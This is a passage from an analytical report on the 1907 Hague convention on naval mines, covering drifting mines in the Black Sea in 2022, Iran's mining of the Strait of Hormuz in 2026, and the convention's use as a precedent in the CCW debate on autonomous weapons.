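In March 2022, a few weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia said that storms had torn about 420 Ukrainian mines from their anchors near Odesa and neighbouring ports. Ukraine denied this and accused Russia of trying to discredit it by setting adrift Ukrainian mines captured in Crimea in 2014. Within days, the Turkish and Romanian navies were destroying drifting mines off their coasts. *War on the coastline* (2023), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, reported fears that hundreds of unmapped mines were in the Black Sea.

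Any breach would probably be of customary law, because it is unclear whether either country is a party to the convention. The two accounts describe different breaches. If the mines broke loose by accident and stayed live, they violated the rule on anchored mines. If Russia released them, the one-hour rule applied. A drifting mine damaged a Romanian minesweeper in September 2022, so at least one stayed live long after it came adrift. No court has decided whose it was. Turkey, Romania and Bulgaria set up a joint mine-clearing group in 2024.

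### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by restricting traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Iran almost certainly mined the strait, but estimates of the number of mines differ widely. Gulf News' *Iran's Hormuz trap* (2026) cited American media reports of at least a dozen by 23 March. CIMSEC's *Mine Warfare* interpreted a remark by President Trump on 9 March as a hint that there were about 80.

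Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which was fighting Iran, but Iranian statements support it. Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that ships "could collide with sea mines". According to *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (Kazianis, 2026), Tehran also claimed that only it knew where the mines were. American officials, whose account Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded* relied on, said instead that small boats had laid the mines in the dark without mapping them and that some had drifted.

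In August, after about four and a half months of work, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command announced that American forces had cleared the established shipping lanes in the Strait of Hormuz. This was narrower than Trump's claim that the navy had removed every mine from the strait's international waters, as Schuler (2026) pointed out in *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz*. The Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships, still warned of drifting or uncharted mines in and near the lanes. On 29 November an American aircraft destroyed an Iranian sea drone that Central Command said was trying to lay more mines. A few days earlier, Iran had claimed that two tankers had hit mines, but maritime authorities had not confirmed it (Schuler 2026, *U.S. Strike Reveals Iran Is Still Trying to Mine Strait of Hormuz*).

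### How lawyers applied the 1907 rules to Hormuz

*Mined and Blockaded*, written in April, makes the fullest case against Iran under the convention. It argues that Iran gave no proper warning and could not make the mines harmless because it had not recorded where it laid them. It does not mention Article 7, under which the convention applies only if all the belligerents are parties to it. Neither Iran nor Israel has ratified the convention, so its rules could bind Iran only as custom.

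The charges also differ in strength. A state that loses track of live mines in a busy strait can hardly claim to have taken every possible precaution. But the convention does not explicitly require records, and it postpones the duty to remove mines until the end of the war, so the article goes too far in calling each further day a continuing breach. On warnings, the Guards did publish charts of safe corridors. Just Security dismissed the charts as coercion because the corridors ran through waters under Iranian surveillance and Iran planned to charge $2 million a ship.

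Whether Article 1 applies also depends on the type of mine. *Guide To Iran's Naval Mines* (Sutton, 2026) describes the Maham-1 as a traditional anchored contact mine, so Article 1 would apply to it. The Maham-3 is anchored but responds to sound, and the Maham-2 lies on the seabed and responds to sound or magnetism. Iranian influence mines can wait several days before arming and let a set number of ships pass before exploding. Gulf News reported that open-source analysts had identified the mines in the strait as the Maham-3 and another sensor-equipped type. If they were right, the most specific rules of 1907 did not cover the mines Iran laid.

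The convention does not explicitly prohibit using mines to deny passage through international straits, although Just Security's earlier article, from March, said it did. The Dutch proposal on straits never reached the final text. The article also cites a better authority, the Newport Manual, which allows a belligerent to mine its own waters in a strait only if neutral merchant ships have a convenient alternative route. The Strait of Hormuz has no such alternative, because it is the only way out of the Persian Gulf by sea.

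*The Closure of the Strait of Hormuz by Iran* (Deligiannis-Virvos, 2026) reaches a more cautious answer using the San Remo Manual. It argues that Iran could close the strait to enemy ships but not to neutral ones, and that a total closure by mines without safe corridors would be illegal. Deligiannis-Virvos did not think Iran had done this by early May, since it was letting a limited number of vessels leave. But he considered it unlawful for Iran to threaten to attack any passing ship, whatever its flag.

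Iran described its policy as control of the strait, not closure. Völkerrechtsblog's *Iran's Legal Strategy in Hormuz* (2026) sets out Iran's defence that it never accepted the modern treaty right of transit through straits, and that notification and inspection let it separate neutral ships from hostile ones. This defence might justify a checkpoint, but it does little to justify mining unless the corridors really were safe and open to neutrals, because a mine cannot check a ship's flag or paperwork.

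Clearance has not followed Article 5 either. The National Maritime Foundation's *Evolving Legalities of Post-Conflict Mine Clearance* concludes that responsibility rests mainly with the belligerents that laid the mines. In Hormuz, however, Iran's enemy did much of the clearing while the war continued, though Iran and Oman have proposed a joint clearance project. American strikes on minelayers limited mining more than any legal process did, but they were acts of war by one belligerent against another.

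### The 2026 guidance on naval warfare

States have since drawn up new guidance, though not a new treaty. A group chaired by Egypt, Indonesia and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) produced the outcome document *Naval warfare* as part of the Global Initiative to Galvanize Political Commitment to International Humanitarian Law. More than 160 states helped develop the initiative's practical steps, according to the ICRC's *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026).

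The document is not intended to create new obligations. It recommends, among other measures, keeping civilian navigation and fishing safe "to the maximum extent feasible", including through clear notification. This would apply to a minefield as much as to any other danger at sea. But the qualification is much like the phrases Benson objected to in 1919, and it again leaves the belligerent to judge what is feasible.

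### Did the convention fail?

Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, thought the mining campaigns of both World Wars amply showed how inadequate the 1907 rules were. He was plainly right if the rules were meant to keep neutral shipping safe. But much of the harm came from conduct the convention allowed, especially anchoring mines on the high seas, so these losses are poor evidence that navies disregard rules they accept.

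Defenders of the convention reply that it shaped mine design, military manuals and the practice of warning ships. The manuals are the clearest example. Geneva Call's *Naval mines and international humanitarian law* explains that the San Remo Manual restates the self-neutralisation rules of Article 1 in more general terms.

The Convention plausibly influenced mine design, but its effect is hard to separate from navies' own interest in keeping live mines from drifting among their ships. The American mines of 1918 had the kind of mechanism that Article 1 requires, but according to Higgins, British anchored mines already had one before the conference met.

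Warnings are the most doubtful of the three. Britain in 1914 and Iran in 2026 both told neutral ships which routes to take and used those routes to control neutral trade. A belligerent may therefore publish a safe route to bring ships within range of its guns, regardless of what the law requires.

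## The treaty as a precedent for rules on autonomous weapons

Lawyers and historians cite the 1907 convention in the debate on autonomous weapons to warn that this kind of arms control fails, to offer a model for new rules, or to argue that its rules already cover some new weapons. All three uses depend partly on how closely a contact mine resembles an autonomous weapon.

### Is a contact mine an autonomous weapon?

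The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper published in October 2025 and later updated, directly cites the 1907 convention as an early case of states regulating autonomous weapons. The paper defines these as weapons that "select and engage" targets without human intervention. Once a person has activated such a weapon, it applies force to whatever its sensors match to a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. It need not use artificial intelligence. The paper therefore counts mines as "rudimentary autonomous weapons".

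The obvious objection to using the treaty as a precedent is that a contact mine does not select its targets. Its target profile is any hull that hits it, and some definitions of autonomous weapons require more than that. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) has spent several years drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as it stood on 18 December 2025, describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. A contact mine engages a target without identifying it, and the draft also leaves room for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". The US Defense Department's law of war manual accepts that mines may be rudimentary autonomous weapons, but the department's Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapons, does not apply to mines.

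The objection is much weaker for influence mines, because their sensors bring them closer to identifying and selecting a target. But the convention, read strictly, does not cover influence mines, even though they are the mines that most resemble modern autonomous weapons.

Autonomous weapons resemble mines more closely from the user's side. The ICRC points out that people who activate an autonomous weapon do not choose, and probably will not know, what will set it off, or exactly when and where. The crews who laid mines off Port Arthur were in the same position, but they knew what a mine would do when a ship struck it. If a weapon's software keeps learning after activation, its user may also be unsure what it will do once triggered.

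### Dunley's argument from failure

Dunley calls mines the original autonomous weapons and treats the 1907 convention as a warning. In his account, arms control failed although Edwardian society condemned mines almost unanimously. Herbert Asquith, the British prime minister, described the mine as "a hellish device". Yet within weeks of war breaking out, his cabinet was discussing mines aimed specifically at neutral ships, and by October 1914 he had ordered minelaying "on a Napoleonic scale".

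Dunley argues that the convention failed because mines were cheap and effective, and a state could plausibly deny having laid them. Each navy expected its enemies to use mines, so it prepared to use them too. He concludes that moral disapproval will not be enough to control autonomous weapons. In his view, the disadvantages of using them must outweigh the advantages, and states need enough transparency to trust that their rivals are complying.

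The record supports most of this explanation. Newberry and Castiglia both defended mines as cheap, and Russia and Ukraine still disagree about whose mines drifted across the Black Sea in 2022. Drones may be easier to trace than mines because their wreckage can contain identifiable parts or recorded data, but tracing them may be harder if several armies build them from the same commercial components.

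The claim about moral consensus is weaker. Public opinion in Britain and the United States may have been nearly united, but only 15 of the 44 delegations at The Hague voted for the five-year ban on unanchored mines. The episode therefore provides little evidence about what happens when governments themselves agree that a weapon is wrong.

Where the convention permitted the harm, the remedy is a stricter treaty. Asquith's conduct is more worrying because it suggests that a government may drop its own objections to a weapon once an enemy uses it, and stricter wording would do little to prevent that.

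The ICRC draws a different lesson from the history of arms control, arguing that the most successful bans came before the weapons reached the battlefield, as with certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in the 1990s. It blames the survival of anti-personnel landmines on military powers that will not give them up before their potential adversaries do, which is close to Dunley's point about navies. The effort to regulate autonomous weapons is already late by this standard, since the ICRC also reports that armed forces use them against missiles, radars and warships. States may have given up blinding lasers easily because few armies wanted them, in which case the timing of the ban mattered less than the ICRC supposes.

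### The 1907 rules beside current proposals

The convention is an attractive model because it limited a self-acting weapon without banning it. The CCW draft and the ICRC both take that approach to most autonomous weapons, but the ICRC would also ban weapons whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, and weapons that target people.

| Subject | 1907 convention | CCW draft of December 2025 | ICRC proposals |
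|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | One hour after control ends for unanchored mines; no fixed limit for anchored mines that stay moored | States should limit it; no figure | A limit; no figure |
| Fail-safe | Mines become harmless when the hour ends or the cable breaks, torpedoes when they miss | Timely deactivation, a self-destruct or similar mechanism, or both | Deactivation by a person; where that is not feasible, an automatic mechanism |
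| Targets | No mining of an enemy's coast solely to intercept commercial shipping | Limits on types of target; "military objects" only | Only objects that are military by nature; never people |
| Area | No general limit | A defined perimeter | A limited area with no civilians present |
| Number of attacks | One per mine, by construction | States should limit it | A limit |
| Warning | Once surveillance ends and military needs permit | No specific rule | No new rule; existing law on warnings applies |
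| Removal after the war | Parties must "do their utmost" | No specific rule | No new rule |

The Convention and the CCW draft are most alike in their fail-safe rules. Article 1 and the draft both rely on human control and on mechanisms that make a weapon harmless. But the draft is worded only in terms of what states "should" do, and it sets no time limit comparable to Article 1's one hour.

The ICRC also wants time limits for a different reason. It argues that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last point at which a human can judge whether the attack is lawful. The user must therefore assess in advance every strike the weapon might make throughout the area and period in which it is active. Circumstances are more likely to change as the area and period grow. For example, a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the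 afternoon. The ICRC therefore wants to confine autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as warships, which remain military targets throughout the war.

On this reasoning, a minefield that stays live for months in a busy sea is very hard to justify, even though Article 3 permits it. The ICRC also does not accept that a self-deactivation mechanism is enough by itself. A user must still take other feasible precautions, which may mean choosing a weapon that a person can call off.

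The convention offers almost no precedent for rules on targets and areas, because the stricter proposals failed in the negotiation. The CCW text has also lost some of its stricter provisions. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the July 2026 draft's detailed measures on human judgement and control, but objected to the removal of the restriction to targets that are military by nature. It also wanted the text to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

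On 3 September the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed a paragraph that dealt partly with manufacturing. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting. He thought "should" might weaken existing obligations, so he left the subject to possible future negotiations.

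The most surprising gaps in the December draft concern warning and removal. Both remain relevant because an autonomous weapon that has switched itself off may still contain live explosive that someone has to find.

### The landmine standards of 1996

States returned to the idea of a built-in time limit in 1996, when they amended the CCW's protocol on landmines. Under the amended protocol, no more than 10 per cent of activated anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of landing. Each mine must also have a back-up, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

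The protocol allows up to 100 of every 1,000 activated mines to be live after a month, but only one after four months. If the self-destruct mechanism fails in 100 mines, the back-up may fail in only one of them. The four-month limit would have allowed three to five of the 3,000 to 5,000 mines off Port Arthur to stay live.

These rules fill two of the gaps in the 1907 convention by setting an acceptable failure rate and by giving states that cannot comply at once a deadline of nine years from the protocol's entry into force. The protocol sets no figures for scatterable anti-vehicle mines, which need self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanisms only "to the extent feasible". It does not apply to anti-ship mines at sea.

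The ICRC's proposals draw more on this protocol than on the convention. If a user cannot switch off an autonomous weapon, the ICRC wants it to have a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up, so that it stops working "when it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was launched". The protocol uses nearly the same words for anti-vehicle mines.

In 1997, a year after the amendment, most states banned anti-personnel landmines. The ICRC takes this as evidence that restrictions were not enough. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because states chose a ban before the amended protocol entered into force in December 1998, and so before anyone could see whether the new standards worked. The United States, Russia and China have joined the protocol but not the ban, which suggests that restrictions can bind powers that will not accept a ban.

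The 1997 treaty left anti-vehicle mines lawful, and the ICRC proposes a similar distinction for autonomous weapons. Its proposed ban covers those "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording very close to the treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. Naval mines attack ships, so the ban would not cover them, even though ships have people aboard.

### Inspecting a mine and inspecting software

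Critics of the analogy can fairly say that a rule like Article 1 would be much harder to verify for autonomous weapons than for mines. A mine's safety mechanism is a physical object, so an inspector can take a mine from a warehouse, cut its cable and see whether it becomes harmless. Software can pass an inspection and then run differently after an update, and a system that learns may change without any update.

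One reply is that states can review a weapon again after it changes. The ICRC holds that they must do so whenever a change, including one from machine learning, affects how the weapon selects or engages targets. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 makes a similar recommendation and adds that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. But each state reviews its own weapons. Under the draft, states would share their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy, so a rival would have little information about them. That is much less transparency than Dunley thinks necessary.

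The 1907 convention gave nobody the right to inspect mines either, so the contrast with autonomous weapons is smaller than it looks. Part of an autonomous weapon can also be as simple as a mine. For example, a timer that cuts the power or disables the warhead can be tested in much the same way as a mine's safety switch, provided the main software cannot override it. Inspectors could measure how often the timer fails, as the 1996 protocol requires for landmines.

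Rules on targets are harder to check. How often a weapon mistakes a fishing boat for a warship depends on the weather, the traffic and the enemy's attempts to deceive it, so an error rate measured at one test range may not hold elsewhere. The 1907 approach is therefore a better model for rules on when a weapon must stop working than for rules on what it may attack.

### Neutral ships and human judgement

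The convention's stated purpose, in its preamble, is to give "peaceful navigation" the security "to which it is entitled". A mine that meets every requirement of the convention may still kill the crew of an enemy battleship without anyone deciding to attack them. Triana complained that mines were the work of an absent enemy, which is close to the modern objection to machines that kill without human judgement, but his amendment concerned only where belligerents laid anchored mines.

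Current proposals go further. The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the use and effects of autonomous weapons. The ICRC is also concerned about enemy soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and so are no longer lawful targets. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of violating such protections.

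Control under Article 1 means keeping a drifting mine away from the wrong ships. It does not require anyone to approve an attack on an intended target, which weakens any defence of the analogy based on human control. The ICRC rightly uses the convention for a narrow point, citing the 1907 rules as a response to weapons with indiscriminate effects. When it argues for special protection of people, it relies on other treaties, such as the bans on anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers.

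Governments disagree about human control of autonomous weapons. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. In a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate says that the expert group's references to control and human judgement create no legal standards beyond existing law. The convention does not help settle this dispute.

### Are sea drones warships, torpedoes or mines?

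The convention might also apply, at least by analogy, to some existing autonomous weapons, most likely uncrewed boats and submarines that carry explosives. Hitoshi Nasu and David Letts ask in the title of a 2020 article whether lethal autonomous craft at sea are warships, torpedoes or naval mines. Specialists disagree. Plotnikov reports that Schmitt and Goddard compare such craft to warships, while Liu finds them more like mines and torpedoes.

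The rules that apply to a sea drone depend on whether it is a warship, a torpedo or a mine. A warship may stop and search merchant vessels, but the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as having a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline, which an uncrewed craft does not obviously have. If the drone is a torpedo, Article 1 of Hague Convention VIII requires it to become harmless when it misses. That rule suits a drone on a single attack run better than one that waits for weeks, because it takes effect only after a miss. If the drone is a mine, the duties to take precautions, give notice and clear up afterwards become relevant.

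Plotnikov declines to define sea drones, but supposes "for the sake of argument" that some of them function as mines. He imagines a drone anchored near an enemy coast, with artificial intelligence that attacks any vessel matching an enemy warship. The drone would still be dangerous after the war, and he argues that the state that placed it must see to its removal, with Article 5 as the closest analogy. He also thinks that using drones solely to intercept commercial shipping would be unlawful, partly because a drone cannot inspect a merchant ship's cargo.

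Plotnikov's example does not quite fit the article, which leaves the coastal state to clear mines that an enemy anchored off its shore. Applied literally, the rule would make the coastal state remove an armed drone built to recognise its own warships. Plotnikov's result is preferable in practice because the state that deployed the drone may be able to recall it or disable it by radio, which nobody could do with a contact mine in 1907. But that reasoning comes from the technology and from general principles of precaution, not from the text. A drone that recognises its target before striking is also closer to an influence mine than to a contact mine. Plotnikov offers the old rules as a stopgap until states write better ones.

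### The CCW decision of November 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory talks that followed, shows that governments viewed the result differently. Austria regretted that a few delegations had made fundamental changes to the text at the last minute, including the deletion of important paragraphs, and it wanted negotiations to begin. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war.

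In October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the CCW committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, ending with a draft protocol. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that a group of seven countries had wanted the draft a year earlier. A few days after the proposal, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

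On 21 November, the CCW's 128 parties agreed only to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The parties did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding, which most states favoured but the United States and Russia were reluctant to accept. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

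The threshold for adoption is higher than the one Britain faced in 1907, when a proposal needed the support of just over half of the delegations. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single government can block the text in 2028 even if the other 127 support it.
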